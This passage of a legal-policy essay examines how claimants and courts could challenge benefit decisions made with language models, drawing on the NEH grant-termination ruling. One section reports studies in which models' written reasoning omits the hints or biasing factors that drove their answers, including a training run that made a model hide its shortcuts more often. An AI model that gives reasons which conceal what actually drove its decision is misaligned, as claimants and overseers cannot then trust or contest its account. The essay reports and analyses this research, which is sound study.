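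### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), the duty to give reasons exists so that citizens can understand and contest a decision. In CK's case, the EU Court of Justice called for an individual explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A language model can write reasons in seconds, in plain language and with details from the file, but those reasons may leave out what really changed the result.

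To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, depending on the model.

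These rates are rough. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases, but the final answer did so in only about 28.6 percent. This gap matters more for claimants, because an office would normally put the final answer in its letter.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks closer to benefit decisions than multiple-choice questions with planted hints. The models decided on loans, job interviews and university admissions. The researchers changed one characteristic in otherwise identical applications and compared the decisions. They counted a characteristic as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models' reasoning cited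 it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

In a test of 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion rather than a majority one. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but wrote that his creditworthiness outweighed them when it approved the loan. Two other models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

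Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points, so they left the great majority of decisions unchanged. But an applicant could not tell from her letter whether her decision was one of those that changed. Some of the factors may be legitimate, and some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. None of the seven models was among the strongest by late 2026. Even so, the models were making the kind of decision that courts review, and the missing factors included some that the law often forbids.

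Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during the run, yet features of the solutions that pointed to shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

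This was a small run outside any production model, but the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar incidents at another leading developer. A vendor that trained a model to write letters that survive appeals might likewise get letters that contain fewer objectionable reasons, even though the decisions are based on such reasons just as often.

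Chains of thought have some value as evidence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into written reasoning to see whether the rest of the text followed them, and found that the role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by AI safety researchers, recommends reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile. For a court, a chain of thought is useful evidence against the authority if it mentions an unlawful factor, but weak evidence in the authority's favour if it mentions only lawful ones.

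### Good reasons for opposite results

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found none of the analyses unsound, and they differed in how much weight they gave the competing arguments. A judge who reviewed only the written reasons could uphold either answer, and might never learn that another run would have produced the other.

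Whether that is a legal defect depends on what the reasons are for. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people who ask why a system decided against them want a justification as well as an account of the causes. A sound justification can exist even if nobody knows what happened inside the model. If Mrs Dunn's caseworker checks the model's reasons against the file and the statute, and adopts them because she agrees, a court could accept them as the office's reasons under the ordinary duty. She must actually do both. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fair hearing requires decision-makers to consider the parties' arguments and then exercise their own judgment.

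The EU standard is harder to meet because it requires a true account of how the controller used a person's data. An office that lets the model decide alone could tell Mrs Dunn which documents it gave the model and what the prompt was, but as of late 2026 it could not guarantee that the reasons in the letter were the ones that led to the cut.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to close this gap by examining the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They look for a pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as an applicant's sex, and can then suppress the pattern to see whether the decision changes. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, earlier work of this kind confirmed that a model's internal representations of demographic traits can cause biased decisions.

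*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that converts the internal computation behind each token of a model's written reasoning into words. It traces how ideas emerge, pass through the model's layers and reach the text. VERITAS uses these traces to train a classifier that flags reasoning that does not match the computation, and to locate where the two diverge.

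Such methods can test a specific suspicion or indicate that a stated reason deserves a closer look. They cannot yet fully explain which facts produced a particular decision and how much each contributed. Classifiers also make mistakes, so a court would need evidence that a classifier was accurate on benefit files before relying on it.

Inspection is therefore more useful to a challenger than to an authority. Mrs Dunn would need to show only one unlawful influence, while the office would need something much closer to a full explanation to show that there was none. But Mrs Dunn would need access to the weights, and a vendor that sells only an online service would probably disclose them only under a protective order, if at all.

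### Running the same file 100 times

A more practical test works without access to the weights or trust in the stated reasons. The register shows two changes of address for Mrs Dunn, but one was only a renumbering of her street. Her expert submits the file to the office's model 100 times, corrects the address history and submits it another 100 times. As a control, the expert also submits the original file with one letter reworded but no facts changed.

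| Version of the file | Runs | Recommendations to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Two changes of address, as registered | 100 | 62 |
| One change of address, corrected | 100 | 31 |
| Two changes of address, letter reworded | 100 | 59 |

Correcting the address lowers the refusal rate by

62 − 31 = 31 percentage points

With 100 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13 points. The reworded letter changed the result by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. The expert has shown that, in this version of the model and for this file, the wrong address made a cut much more likely. She could show this even if the letter to Mrs Dunn never mentioned her address.

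The control is necessary because wording can matter too. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models rewrite US consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then decided on a remedy. In 2.6 to 6.3 percent of comparisons, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions on whether to pay money. Some rewrites altered relevant facts by mistake, but the inconsistency persisted among those that passed an independent check. All three systems responded far more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style.

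With a fixed formula, the test would show whether the mistake changed Mrs Dunn's result, but here it cannot. The model recommends a cut 62 times in 100 with the wrong address and 31 times in 100 with the right one. On average, half of the cuts would therefore have happened anyway, and nobody can tell whether hers was one of them. She may fail if the law requires her to prove that the mistake changed her result, but she has a strong case if she only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to demand a review under Huang and Grote's definition of contestability.

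The test can also miss influences, because it covers only the facts that someone thinks to change, and two facts may matter only in combination. Arcuschin and colleagues generated their candidate factors automatically, which helps, but their method still missed 15 percent of the secret biases they planted in a model. A difference in refusal rates also does not show that a factor was unlawful or that the caseworker followed the recommendation.

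The test has to use the same system that the office used. In the study of Jev, the researchers requested the "latest" version and did not record which version answered in their main runs. They could identify it only because a separate test on the same day had logged it. A housing office that did the same might be unable to say, a year later, which model had assessed Mrs Dunn. If her expert then got 20 cuts in 100 runs, the fall from 62 could be due to an update.

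Besides the model version, the office would have to save the prompt, the file as submitted, the temperature, the reasoning level and the output. According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers can choose how much reasoning its models do, and the default is high for Gemini 3 Flash but minimal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The office would also have to keep the model version available, or have the vendor do so, until the time for appeals has passed.

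This changes the meaning of the Houston standard, under which a teacher had to be able to verify or replicate her score. A rerun that recommends keeping the benefit does not prove that the first run malfunctioned. On hardware that the office controls, an engineer could remove the randomness so that every rerun of Mrs Dunn's file ends in "cut", but a few different words in a letter might still reverse the result. A judge would learn more from how often the model recommends a cut over many runs and several wordings than from a single exact copy of the original output.

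### The standards that carry over best

A model can be validated without being understood. To meet duties like those of the Canadian prison service and the South Wales police, a housing office could compare a language model's recommendations with carefully checked decisions, separately for each group of claimants. It could also swap names in test files and see whether the recommendations changed. Unlike the police in *Bridges*, it would have enough data, because it can create as many test files as it wants.

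A good average can hide unstable individual decisions. In Priest's study, the rates of monetary remedies differed by no more than half a percentage point between writing styles associated with different groups. An auditor who looked only at these rates would find little wrong, even though some decisions changed with the wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a starker contrast for a model that grades other models' answers. Rerunning the model unchanged moved the total score by about one point but altered 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes. A validation study for benefit decisions would need to report both the aggregate result and the share of individual decisions that change.

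Validation comes under strain when one general-purpose model serves thousands of uses. COMPAS had a limited set of purposes, and Wisconsin still had no local study of it. If 2,000 public offices each used a model for a different task, and the vendor released four versions a year, full validation would require

2,000 × 4 = 8,000 studies a year

General benchmarks reduce this work but cannot replace it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, advises readers to treat its rankings as broad tiers, because the uncertainty in its AI-graded measures is about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. An office can use such a ranking to help rule out weak models, but not to find out how often the chosen one wrongly cuts a housing benefit.

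The legality standard also works well for language models, because a judge can compare a decision with the statute without knowing how the model reached it. But in Robodebt, one legal argument undermined hundreds of thousands of debts because the software had made the same mistake for everyone. A language model might apply the right rule to most files and the wrong one to a few, with no common formula for a court to declare unlawful. Unless the fault is in the prompt, claimants may have to prove their cases one by one. Comparing a decision with the statute is also less useful where the law gives officials broad discretion, which is where an office has most reason to use a language model instead of a simple program.

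A working copy may be easier to supply than it was for the drug-cost model. The vendor can keep the weights secret and still let Mrs Dunn's expert send test files to the same version of the model, with the same prompt, that the office used. Access to the vendor's public chatbot would not be enough, because the office's prompt, settings and supporting documents could produce different results. An advice centre could run such tests for many claimants, but Mrs Dunn would find it very hard to run them alone.

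Wisconsin's standard is the easiest to meet, because any office can attach a warning to a recommendation. But the warning's effect would be as hard to check as it was in *Loomis*.

### Citizen checks and self-learning

A language model that read ballot papers could in principle satisfy the German voting standard if people could still count the ballots by hand. People could check some benefit decisions in a similar way. If the model extracts Mrs Dunn's wages from her payslips and an ordinary formula calculates the benefit, she can check the wages against her payslips and redo the calculation. But if the model recommends a cut because her file as a whole suggests undeclared income, she cannot check the recommendation this way.

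On the narrow reading of the French and EU limits on self-learning systems, an office may use a language model with fixed weights if it also controls when to switch versions. An automatic update would be risky under the French rule, which requires the authority's own control and approval. The EU wording refers only to human intervention or review, so a review by the vendor's engineers might be enough.

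A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Suppose the office gives the model access to a growing archive of its earlier recommendations. After a run of fraud cases in one street, the model might start recommending cuts for other tenants there, even though no engineer has changed the weights or the prompt. A court concerned with control over the criteria could reasonably treat this system as self-learning even on the narrow reading.

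On the broad reading, the limits also cover criteria learned in training, so language models would fail wherever the limits apply. A detailed prompt would not solve this, since the model's interpretation of the prompt also comes from training. But the French rule covers only fully automated decisions and the EU rule covers only air passengers' data, so neither reading would prohibit language models throughout public administration.

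### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Defenders of AI decisions can reply that people are opaque too. A caseworker who cuts Mrs Dunn's benefit cannot inspect her own brain, and the reasons she gives in her letter may not be why she made the decision. Müller cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding more from machines is a double standard, and adds that people are not very good at explaining themselves.

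*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI models grading other models' answers repeated their own verdicts 86 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, compared with 81 percent agreement between people in an earlier study. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures a model's agreement with itself and the second measures agreement between different people. Agreement between different models is a closer comparison to the human figure, and the paper found that models disagreed with each other on a considerable share of items.

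Researchers have also challenged the best-known evidence against human decision-makers. Earlier studies of US asylum cases found large differences between judges' approval rates, and one called the system "refugee roulette". In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) reanalysed applications filed between 2007 and 2014, comparing each judge with colleagues who could have received the same cases, and found limited disparity. They also explain that approval rates reveal little about agreement, because two judges who each approve half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. Since only one judge decides each case, researchers can calculate limits on how often judges would agree but cannot observe it directly. They conclude that agreement may be substantial.

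A language model's consistency is easier to test than a caseworker's. An expert can run Mrs Dunn's file through the model 100 times and measure how often the results agree, whereas a caseworker who sees the file again will remember it. In that sense, the model is less opaque than the caseworker, as long as the office saves what the test requires.

A lawyer can also cross-examine the caseworker, and her superiors can discipline her if she lied. A model can answer follow-up questions, but its answers are more generated text, which may not reflect the computation behind the decision either. One caseworker's prejudice affects only the people whose files she handles, while a hidden preference in a widely used model can affect applicants in every office that relies on it. On appeal, another official can take a fresh look at the case, but the same model may repeat its mistake.

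The reply is therefore persuasive against a demand that every model output be fully explained, which no court has made of officials either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) takes a similar position, accepting published principles, short, plain-language letters giving reasons, and a reliable second review as substitutes where explaining each decision isn't feasible. The reply does not excuse an office from the duties courts already impose on human decisions, such as acting within the statute, considering the evidence and giving the claimant a real chance to answer. It also gives no reason to refuse Mrs Dunn a rerun of the model with the correct address, a test she could never have demanded of a caseworker.

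## What the rulings imply for rules on public bodies and AI developers

In spring 2025, Justin Fox of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sent ChatGPT short descriptions of humanities grants and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The new administration had told agencies to stop funding DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). In early April, officials ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in New York ruled the terminations unlawful in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

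### How ChatGPT's answers helped end grants

NEH staff had already rated how closely each grant related to DEI. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". Each answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term and did not read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answer was yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for a project to preserve tapes of Boston Pops concerts. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in the final lists, and 1,057 grants ended because of a supposed link to DEI.

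The law gives the NEH's chair the power to award and end these grants. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded, "it's your decision". DOGE refused and sent the termination letters under his name. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf" and held that DOGE had no authority to make the decision. She also held that the government had violated free speech by punishing viewpoints it disliked, and equal protection by choosing which grants to end based on race, religion, sex and similar characteristics.

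The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

She did not need to know how ChatGPT worked, because the prompt contained the unlawful criterion. In hundreds of cases, the written answer also showed that ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. If Fox had instead asked ChatGPT to rate scholarly merit, and it had given the same subjects lower ratings without mentioning them, the evidence would have been much weaker and the scholars would have needed to test the model.

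The scholars could not have learned about ChatGPT from the termination letter that McMahon reproduces, which cited new priorities and the president's agenda. The 27 documents in the government's first court record did not mention AI either. In July 2025, McMahon found that the scholars had not shown they were likely to win on their argument that DOGE lacked authority. That December, she ordered the government to complete the record. It produced about 3,700 more documents, which helped the scholars win on that argument.

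Her ruling is a trial court decision, and the government appealed it on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. No decision on the appeal appears to be public.

### The gap between the office and the developer

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, was not a defendant. Nobody in the government had given ChatGPT a definition of DEI, so the one it applied came largely from its training. Abiri describes a broader version of this problem, in which developers of frontier models set guardrails and "constitutions" that affect people worldwide, although no public body has authorised them to make such rules.

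Rulings against public bodies do not directly reach these choices. The Houston school district and the South Wales police both had to answer for software whose vendor withheld crucial information. A language model divides the information further. If Mrs Dunn's housing office used one to recommend a benefit cut, her expert would need several things:

| What the expert needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
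| Mrs Dunn's file and the office's prompt | The office |
| The model version and settings | The office, if it recorded them |
| Access to the same version a year later | Usually the developer |
| The weights and training data | Usually only the developer |
| The error rate on housing files | Nobody, until someone tests it |

A court can order the office to hand over its prompt, but an order against the office cannot restore a model version that the developer has withdrawn. The office therefore needs to secure continued access to the model version before it buys the system.

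### Contract terms and records

Idaho's dispute over the assessment manual shows why public bodies should settle access when they sign a contract. A contract for a language model should require the developer to document known weaknesses, announce new versions and keep old ones available for appeals. It should also let claimants' experts test the model under reasonable confidentiality terms. Italy's highest administrative court similarly held that companies accept transparency when they supply software for public decisions.

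Article 30 of Italy's public contracts code already requires authorities to obtain source code, but for a language model they would also need to be able to test it. The closest EU equivalent is the AI Act's duty to provide information to users of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed this duty until December 2027. In the United States, a 2024 White House memorandum, M-24-10, required federal agencies to monitor AI that affected people's rights and to offer remedies for adverse decisions, as Abiri notes. The White House replaced the memorandum in April 2025, but a statute would be harder to change.

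A small town has little bargaining power over a frontier developer, but authorities can buy together. If 200 housing offices share a €300,000 study of the same model on the same task, each pays

300,000 / 200 = €1,500

Each office would still have to check that its own claimants resemble those in the study.

The contract also has to let the office keep proper records. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts review a federal agency's decision on the "whole record", which McMahon took to include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. When an office uses a language model, the record should include everything an expert needs to rerun the file. Fox's spreadsheet happened to preserve his question and ChatGPT's answers. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the central tool of the review was a spreadsheet that several people could edit.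 An office therefore needs to save a fixed copy on the day it decides.

The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, though the EU has postponed this duty too. Six months is probably too short. The government produced the documents on ChatGPT in January 2026, nine months after the terminations. A scholar who had waited for those documents before suing might have found the logs deleted.

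Records of version changes also matter because agencies may make rules by updating a model instead of consulting the public, a warning Abiri cites from the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron. If a new version recommends cuts for 9 percent of files, up from 6 percent, while the claimants and the statute stay the same, the office has in effect become stricter without announcing it. The Arkansas ruling in *Ledgerwood* also depended on an unannounced change. A court might not treat a routine update as a new rule, but a legislature could require offices to publish changes of this size.

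### When a tool may not decide

The Houston ruling suggests a rule that would bar public bodies from using software for high-stakes decisions if the vendor keeps it secret. French law has had a similar rule since 2018, but only for fully automated decisions.

The French rule would not have helped the scholars much, because two DOGE officials chose the grants and a third official's name was on the letters. A better rule would also cover decisions in which officials rely heavily on the software's output. The EU Court of Justice took this approach to credit scores in *SCHUFA*.

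Legislators would also have to define "examining" a tool. If it means explaining every output, the rule bans language models from these decisions. A more workable definition would require that the office know how often the model is wrong on files like the claimant's, and that an independent expert be able to run the same version with corrected facts.

### Test cases and auditors

Eisai won a working copy of the drug-cost model so that it could run its own tests. *Beyond Explanation* proposes giving similar access to people who have not yet gone to court. In high-risk areas, licensed representatives would run the tests for them, which would make it harder for fraudsters to search for weak points.

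The paper suggests building on existing practices, such as testing under the US Fair Housing Act of 1968. In a typical test, two people who differ in race but have similar finances ask about the same flat, and investigators compare the answers. The act is still in force but covers only housing discrimination. Most benefit claimants would need a new law to get such tests, and that law would have to make the benefits office tell them when it had used a model. The NEH scholars, for example, could not have asked to test ChatGPT before they knew it had been used.

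Test access also cannot create a legal claim where none exists. The survey in *Beyond Explanation* includes six cases against online platforms in which the challengers had full access to evidence. The challengers lost all six because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Independent auditors could examine material that claimants and their experts may not see, such as training data. Such audits would extend the confidential review by courts and regulators that the EU Court of Justice required in the CK case, and would supply the independent check that the SyRI judges found missing. But an auditor chosen and paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient. For benefit decisions, the public body or a regulator should appoint the auditor and publish at least the error rates.

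### What the rules for frontier developers add

Some newer rules apply to developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

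The United States has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline follows from an accord that companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

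Both sets of rules can expose problems even if nobody sues. Neither gives Mrs Dunn a right to test the model that assessed her, and an audit of a company's safety controls may never cover housing benefits. A regulator with access to the developer could still help her by confirming that her expert tested the same version the office had used.

Abiri makes a more basic objection to relying on audits. Audits can show that a system is safe or accurate, but people also ask what right a company has to set the rules that govern them. A public body can partly answer this by writing its own criteria into the prompt and publishing them. Fox did not do this, even for the one term that mattered.

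### Limits and objections

Courts usually act after the harm is done. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian, had a $60,000 grant for a book on resistance to white supremacist organising. He says its terms barred him from teaching, so he had no other income when it was terminated in April 2025. The grant period ran out that August, more than eight months before McMahon's final ruling. She had suspended the terminations earlier but had not ordered the NEH to pay, because she believed only another court could. Her final ruling did cover a whole class of grant recipients, so they did not each have to sue.

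The rulings offer even less guidance on the most severe risks from frontier models. If someone used a model to shut down a power grid, the victims would not have received a decision they could appeal, and a right to reasons would not protect them. Some of the underlying duties are still relevant, because a developer can test for dangerous abilities before release, keep records and submit secret material to confidential review. But legislators would have to impose those duties directly, because the courts derived them from the state's obligations to particular people.

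Strict rules can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose a housing office receives 600 applications a month and its caseworkers can decide 500. After a year, 1,200 people are waiting. If a language model would let the office decide 650 a month, banning it would make applicants wait longer. The office could shorten the wait by using the model to approve clear cases and sending possible refusals to a caseworker. But it might later demand repayment from people the model wrongly approved.

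Rules that apply only to fully automated decisions give agencies a reason to add a nominal human signature. McMahon looked past McDonald's signature by asking who had really decided, but she had thousands of documents and sworn testimony. A regulator could use a test that needs less evidence. It could require an agency to insert 20 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into its caseworkers' normal work, and to stop any wrong decision before it took effect. If the caseworkers corrected only three of the 20, the regulator would have good grounds to treat the agency's decisions as automated.
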